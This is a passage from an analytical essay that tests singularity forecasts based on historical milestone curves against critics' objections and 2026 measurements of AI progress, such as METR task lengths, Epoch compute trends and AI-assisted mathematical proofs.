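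Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about how AI will spread, but both expect change to speed up by much more than the sevenfold maximum on the milestone lists. Neither bases this on the lists, so the objection that past steps were modest does not refute them. It does apply to anyone who calculates a singularity date from intervals that shrink by a factor of two or three and then expects the next interval to last only days. Someone who expects a sudden jump because machines will take over research must instead defend a claim about how quickly machines can design, build and test their successors, which the milestones don't show.

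## What the trend says about strong AI in the coming decades

The dates of past milestones don't indicate whether the next one will be a thinking machine, a drug that stops ageing or a world government. In *Technological Singularity*, Potapov adds separate premises about technology to argue for strong AI. He claims that the accelerating sequence of metasystem transitions holds even if strong AI is impossible, and that the doubling times of the competing technologies justify expecting superhuman AI within a few decades.

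### From the next transition to AI

Potapov's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Another metasystem transition will probably take place within a few decades.
2. The new system will run on whichever technology speeds up its own development fastest.
3. AI can improve itself faster than genetically enhanced people or emulated brains can.
4. The next transition will therefore probably come through AI.

He calls the conclusion a belief that might be false and declines to defend it. (He also keeps the term "strong AI" for machines with every human quality, including consciousness. His argument needs only machines that can do the intellectual work.)

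The forecast of another transition rests on the two regularities that Potapov took from Kurzweil's lists, so the problems with those lists affect the forecast too. Even if we trust the regularities, the next milestone could come at any time from 2027 to the 2050s, so the forecast can't be much more precise than "within a few decades." That claim is safe partly because so many things could count as a transition. The forecast also assumes that nobody stops the process. Potapov thinks nobody can, because every country would have to ban every relevant technology.

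The fastest-improving technology will not necessarily bring about the next transition, because a slower one may need less improvement. Suppose one technology doubles in power every two years but must become a thousand times more powerful before it matters. That would take about twenty years, while a competitor that takes fifteen years to double but needs to double only once would arrive sooner. A short doubling time guarantees only that a technology will lead eventually. Similarly, bacteria can reproduce in under an hour and animals take weeks or years, yet nervous systems evolved in animals.

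Potapov's comparison of the technologies is more convincing. Genetic enhancement can advance only one round per generation. One commenter on *Summary* (Harris, 2024), an outline of a philosophy paper on the singularity, takes the optimistic view that selecting embryos for intelligence could produce many people smarter than anyone who has ever lived, but even those people would first have to grow up.

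Emulation means copying a particular brain into a computer in enough detail for the copy to think. As Potapov explains in the collection by Logan and Braga, simulating every neuron would take far more computing power than human-level AI needs. To reduce the computation, researchers would have to know which biochemical details they could leave out, and by then they would understand intelligence well enough to build it directly. His example of a difficult detail was protein folding. Two years after he wrote, the AI system AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures, which helps emulation but also shows that AI was further along.

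As of 2026, Potapov is clearly right about the order, but the order alone can't be used to derive a date. Only the first of the three premises includes a date, and that premise comes from the milestones and is the weakest of the three.

### Could the acceleration continue without strong AI?

Potapov's claim that the sequence does not need strong AI holds for the past. Almost all the milestones came before computers, so a proof that machines can never think would not change the record. He adds that people with computers already form a kind of superintelligence, since they do many things that nobody could do with pen and paper, and he sees no reason for its growth to stop.

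The half-year doubling time he predicts is harder to defend without strong AI. A working brain emulation would be a machine as capable as a person, so if strong AI is impossible, emulation is too. The remaining routes to a transition are enhanced people, links between brains and computers, and better tools. All of these depend on people, who take decades to raise and hours to read a report. A reader who rejects strong AI can therefore still expect another transition, but has little reason to expect such a short doubling time.

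Conversely, whether AI researchers can build strong AI does not depend on whether the intervals between milestones such as the Cambrian explosion and the steam engine follow a curve.

### What computers are supposed to lack

In *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, communication scholar Adriana Braga and physicist Robert Logan (2017) make the most sweeping objection to the AI part of the argument. They hold that no computer can match human intelligence, because intelligence depends on having a self. They argue that only living things have purposes of their own, and that without purposes there can be no emotion, curiosity, imagination, humour or wisdom. In their view, a computer is a logic device like a very fast abacus. It can win at chess or Go because these games are closed systems with fixed rules, whereas science advances when somebody breaks the rules of the old theory.

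Part of this dispute is about the word "intelligence". Braga and Logan admit that they chose their list of qualities subjectively, and they accept a reviewer's suggestion that they may be defining a humane form of intelligence. They also compare human and machine intelligence to apples and oranges, but if the two can't be compared, it doesn't follow that machines will never be ahead. A missing quality matters to a forecast of strong AI only if machines fail at some kind of intellectual work because they lack it, and a machine may not need a sense of humour to design a better chip.

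Braga and Logan also argue that a computer cannot produce new knowledge, because logic can only restate what people already know. Results in mathematics contradict this. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In July the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Fable, and judged that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof follows from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, but nobody had found it in the 167 years since Riemann posed the hypothesis.

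A defender could fairly answer that mathematics is also a closed system, and that people chose all three problems. Braga and Logan quote Einstein's view that posing a problem often matters more than solving it, and 25 winners of the Fields Medal complained in September 2026 that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, although he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. The remaining objection concerns choosing worthwhile questions, which is a real part of research, but it is much narrower than "no computer can think".

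In their editorial for the same collection, Logan and Braga add an example from astronomy. Because of a glitch, software at one gravitational-wave detector discarded a signal from two colliding neutron stars, and scientists found it only when one of them, Reed Essick, checked the data by hand. Logan and Braga conclude that AI alone will never entirely replace human intelligence, but a fault in one program is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

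The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's objection in the collection is better because it can be tested. In 2018 she pointed out that AI systems failed in ways no person would. A translation program took the "pen" holding a pig to be a writing instrument, and a vision program misidentified the furniture in a living room when a picture of an elephant appeared in the corner. She inferred that the systems did not understand their inputs, and she was certain that forecasts of human-level AI in the mid-2020s would be wrong. Today's models rarely make mistakes like the one about the pig, but her concern about reliability still applies because AI agents fail at many tasks that their users expect them to manage.

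Potapov replies to such critics that well-known arguments against thinking machines, such as those of John Searle and Roger Penrose, apply only to digital computers, and that other kinds of hardware might escape them. This is true, but it does little to support forecasts of strong AI in the next few decades, because the AI now advancing runs on digital computers.

### Whether improvement gets harder

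The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. He doubts what is supposed to happen next, when machines improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt:

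- Good ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond where the easy ones have been caught. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
- One slow component can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.
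- Resources and physical laws set limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

Thorstad's best example of the first point is the computer chip. Keeping up the two-year doubling of transistor counts from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. But the example also shows why it matters who does the research. The philosopher Toby Ord describes the possibilities with an equation that economists use:

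speed of improvement = kAᵖ

Here A is the level reached so far and k is a constant. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is ½, the level rises with the square of time, which is slower. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and has a singularity date.

Thorstad's figures allow a rough estimate of p. Over those 43 years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold, while progress per unit of research effort fell by a factor of 18. Research productivity therefore fell roughly in inverse proportion to the 0.2 power of the transistor count. With a fixed number of researchers, p would be about 0.8, and growth would gradually fall behind an exponential. If machines did the research, and their total effort rose in proportion to the transistor count, p would be about 1.8, and growth would be faster than exponential despite the diminishing returns.

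The estimate leaves out factories, energy and experiments, to which Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies. This is his strongest argument against infinite growth, and a minimum length for each cycle of improvement leads to the same conclusion. Bottlenecks are a weaker objection to Potapov, because if one limited the speed-up to a factor of ten, a two-year doubling time would still fall to under two and a half months.

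The argument from chess ratings is also flawed, because the Elo scale used to rate players is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means odds of a hundred to one, so steady gains in points are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Whether a machine's ability has grown linearly or exponentially depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

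In the discussion under Harris's summary, the AI forecaster Jaime Sevilla objected that standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he never called diminishing returns decisive. He thinks they raise the burden of proof, and that the leading arguments for a singularity do not meet it. He also regards economic growth as a separate subject. Harris partly agrees, because an AI that automates most jobs might still not be intelligent enough to overpower humanity. But Potapov's forecast needs only rapid growth, so Sevilla's objection supports that forecast more than it weakens Thorstad's argument.

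The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and none to faster growth in computing power. It saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take much of this on trust. The result surprised some specialists, including the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in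 2027*.

An earlier METR experiment fits Thorstad's view better, because AI models found easy improvements cheaply and then fell behind human researchers. The experiment used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to cut it further. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent, and that none was cheaper than human researchers beyond a budget of about $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought most of the AI's ideas were usable but many were unoriginal.

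The models in that experiment are older than the ones METR found at Anthropic, and Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. The results are compatible because AI can double a company's pace before it can do the hardest research alone. Thorstad can still reply, correctly, that one year of acceleration in one company is weak evidence about growth through many orders of magnitude.

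### The half-year prediction

Potapov's prediction of a doubling time under half a year means complexity would more than quadruple each year. He doesn't explain how he got this figure. If transistor counts, which double every two years, represent the present level, a shrink factor between 2 and 3 would give the next level a doubling time of 8 to 12 months.

Several measures of AI are now growing at about the predicted rate. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li, also of Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of all the chips sold so far to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December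 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so that a given level of performance takes about a sixth of the computation it took a year earlier.

METR also measures the longest software tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. By May 2026 the figure had reached about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The figure therefore doubled almost eight times in a little over three years.

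| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | 1.4-fold | 24 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Capacity of all AI chips sold so far to run agents | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |
| Length of software tasks AI can complete | almost 6-fold | just under 5 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6-fold | just over 4.5 months |

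Three of the five are under half a year, but none of them measures complexity in Potapov's sense, which is about levels of control and what they can do. Chip sales measure quantity, and doubling the number of identical chips in a warehouse does not make it more complex. The capacity to run agents is closer to a count of how many requests the hardware could serve at once, and it is a calculated figure. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that one leading chip achieved only about half its calculated capacity in a test with a real model. Gains in algorithmic efficiency may even reflect a decrease in complexity, since a program that does the same job with less computation has often become simpler.

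Task length looks like the best candidate because it concerns what the systems can do, though METR's figure is only the length at which a model succeeds half the time, on software tasks that a computer can mark. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the lengths are much shorter at 80 percent success, and that the tasks do not represent intelligence in general. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. The estimates for the most capable models are also very uncertain. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a range of 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time since GPT-4 could be from 3.5 to 5.6 months.

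There are so many measures available that it is easy to find one that agrees with Potapov's prediction. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports one that exceeds it by a factor of six, and someone trying to refute Potapov could choose transistors instead. No result can count against his prediction until he specifies a measure and says when the new system counts as having emerged.

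He also needs the growth rate to last. Doubling every half-year means a thousandfold increase in five years and about a trillionfold increase in twenty. Hardware capacity is unlikely to keep growing that fast. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity to run agents as those sold a year earlier, a doubling time of seven months. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow to the same rate. The last new chip generation increased capacity per chip eightfold, while Epoch AI expects the next to increase it by a factor of about 2.2.

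Money is a tighter limit. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that capital spending by five large technology companies rose 118 percent in a year and reached 2.3 percent of American GDP. At that pace, it would equal all of today's GDP in about five years. Growth that depends on such spending must therefore slow soon, regardless of progress in algorithms.

### What direct evidence adds to the curve

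Forecasts of strong AI can now draw on measurements of AI itself. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above what the earlier trend predicted. The index can show a change in the pace of progress, but it has no score that marks strong AI.

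OpenAI's figures are more relevant because they concern real work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimates that its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. In October they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. An AI that fails at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks isn't yet as capable as a researcher, even if another AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

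In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasts based on METR's tasks are far too optimistic. At OpenAI, the length of the tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. Real work is messier than a test, and Naam is right that it is the better guide. But the data cover only four months, and task length still grew during that time.

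Other forecasters made the opposite mistake. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and the general public had underestimated progress most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

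These errors suggest that caution alone is not a safe way to forecast, but they do not support the milestone curve, which did not predict any of the quantities Todd scored. In 2000 the curve might have helped someone who assumed that the next fifty years would bring nothing as important as the transistor. Today it adds very little, because a forecaster who had never heard of it would already expect strong AI within decades from the research tasks, the proofs and the acceleration at Anthropic. The curve's wide range of dates for the next milestone would hardly change that estimate.

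The curve is still useful only as an answer to Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence. If change has sped up many times before, another acceleration is less extraordinary. How much less depends on whether the pattern is real, and even if it is, its steps are modest, far smaller than an intelligence explosion.

Alexey Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, gives the curve more weight. (He is not Valentin Turchin, who proposed the theory of metasystem transitions.) He counts the curve's convergence around 2025 to 2030 as one of five partly independent reasons to put the probability of dangerous AI before 2030 at 10 percent or more. The others are hardware, the performance of neural networks, surveys of experts, and a statistical argument about when in the history of AI research an observer is likely to live. The convergence is poor support, since it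 largely reflects when the lists were drawn up. His evidence about hardware and neural networks, which concerned AI directly, is the part that has held up, although he concedes that his earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, were wrong.

### Does the arrival of AI fit the hyperbola or the S-curve?

Modis's date for AI, 2023, falls almost exactly halfway between the hyperbola's 2012 and his S-curve's 2033. It confirms neither.

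A different definition of the AI milestone would favour one curve over the other. Dating it to the image-recognition successes of 2012 would favour the hyperbola. If the milestone is instead strong AI, and that arrives in 2033, the S-curve will have been exactly right. Modis and Kurzweil both expected AI to be a milestone long before it became one, so the only thing left to test is its date, which depends on the definition.

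AI is not clearly a metasystem transition either, because it does not yet control human culture. People still decide which problems AI works on, though that could change quickly if machines began to direct research.

The arrival of strong AI would raise the same difficulty. If it came in 2035, twelve years after Modis's date for AI, the interval between milestones would have shrunk by a factor of 2.3, as the milestone lists suggest. But steady progress in chips and algorithms could also lead to strong AI in 2035 without any law of history. And a historian who treated the AI of 2023 and the strong AI of 2035 as a single milestone, as Modis did with the transistor and nuclear energy, would find no new interval.
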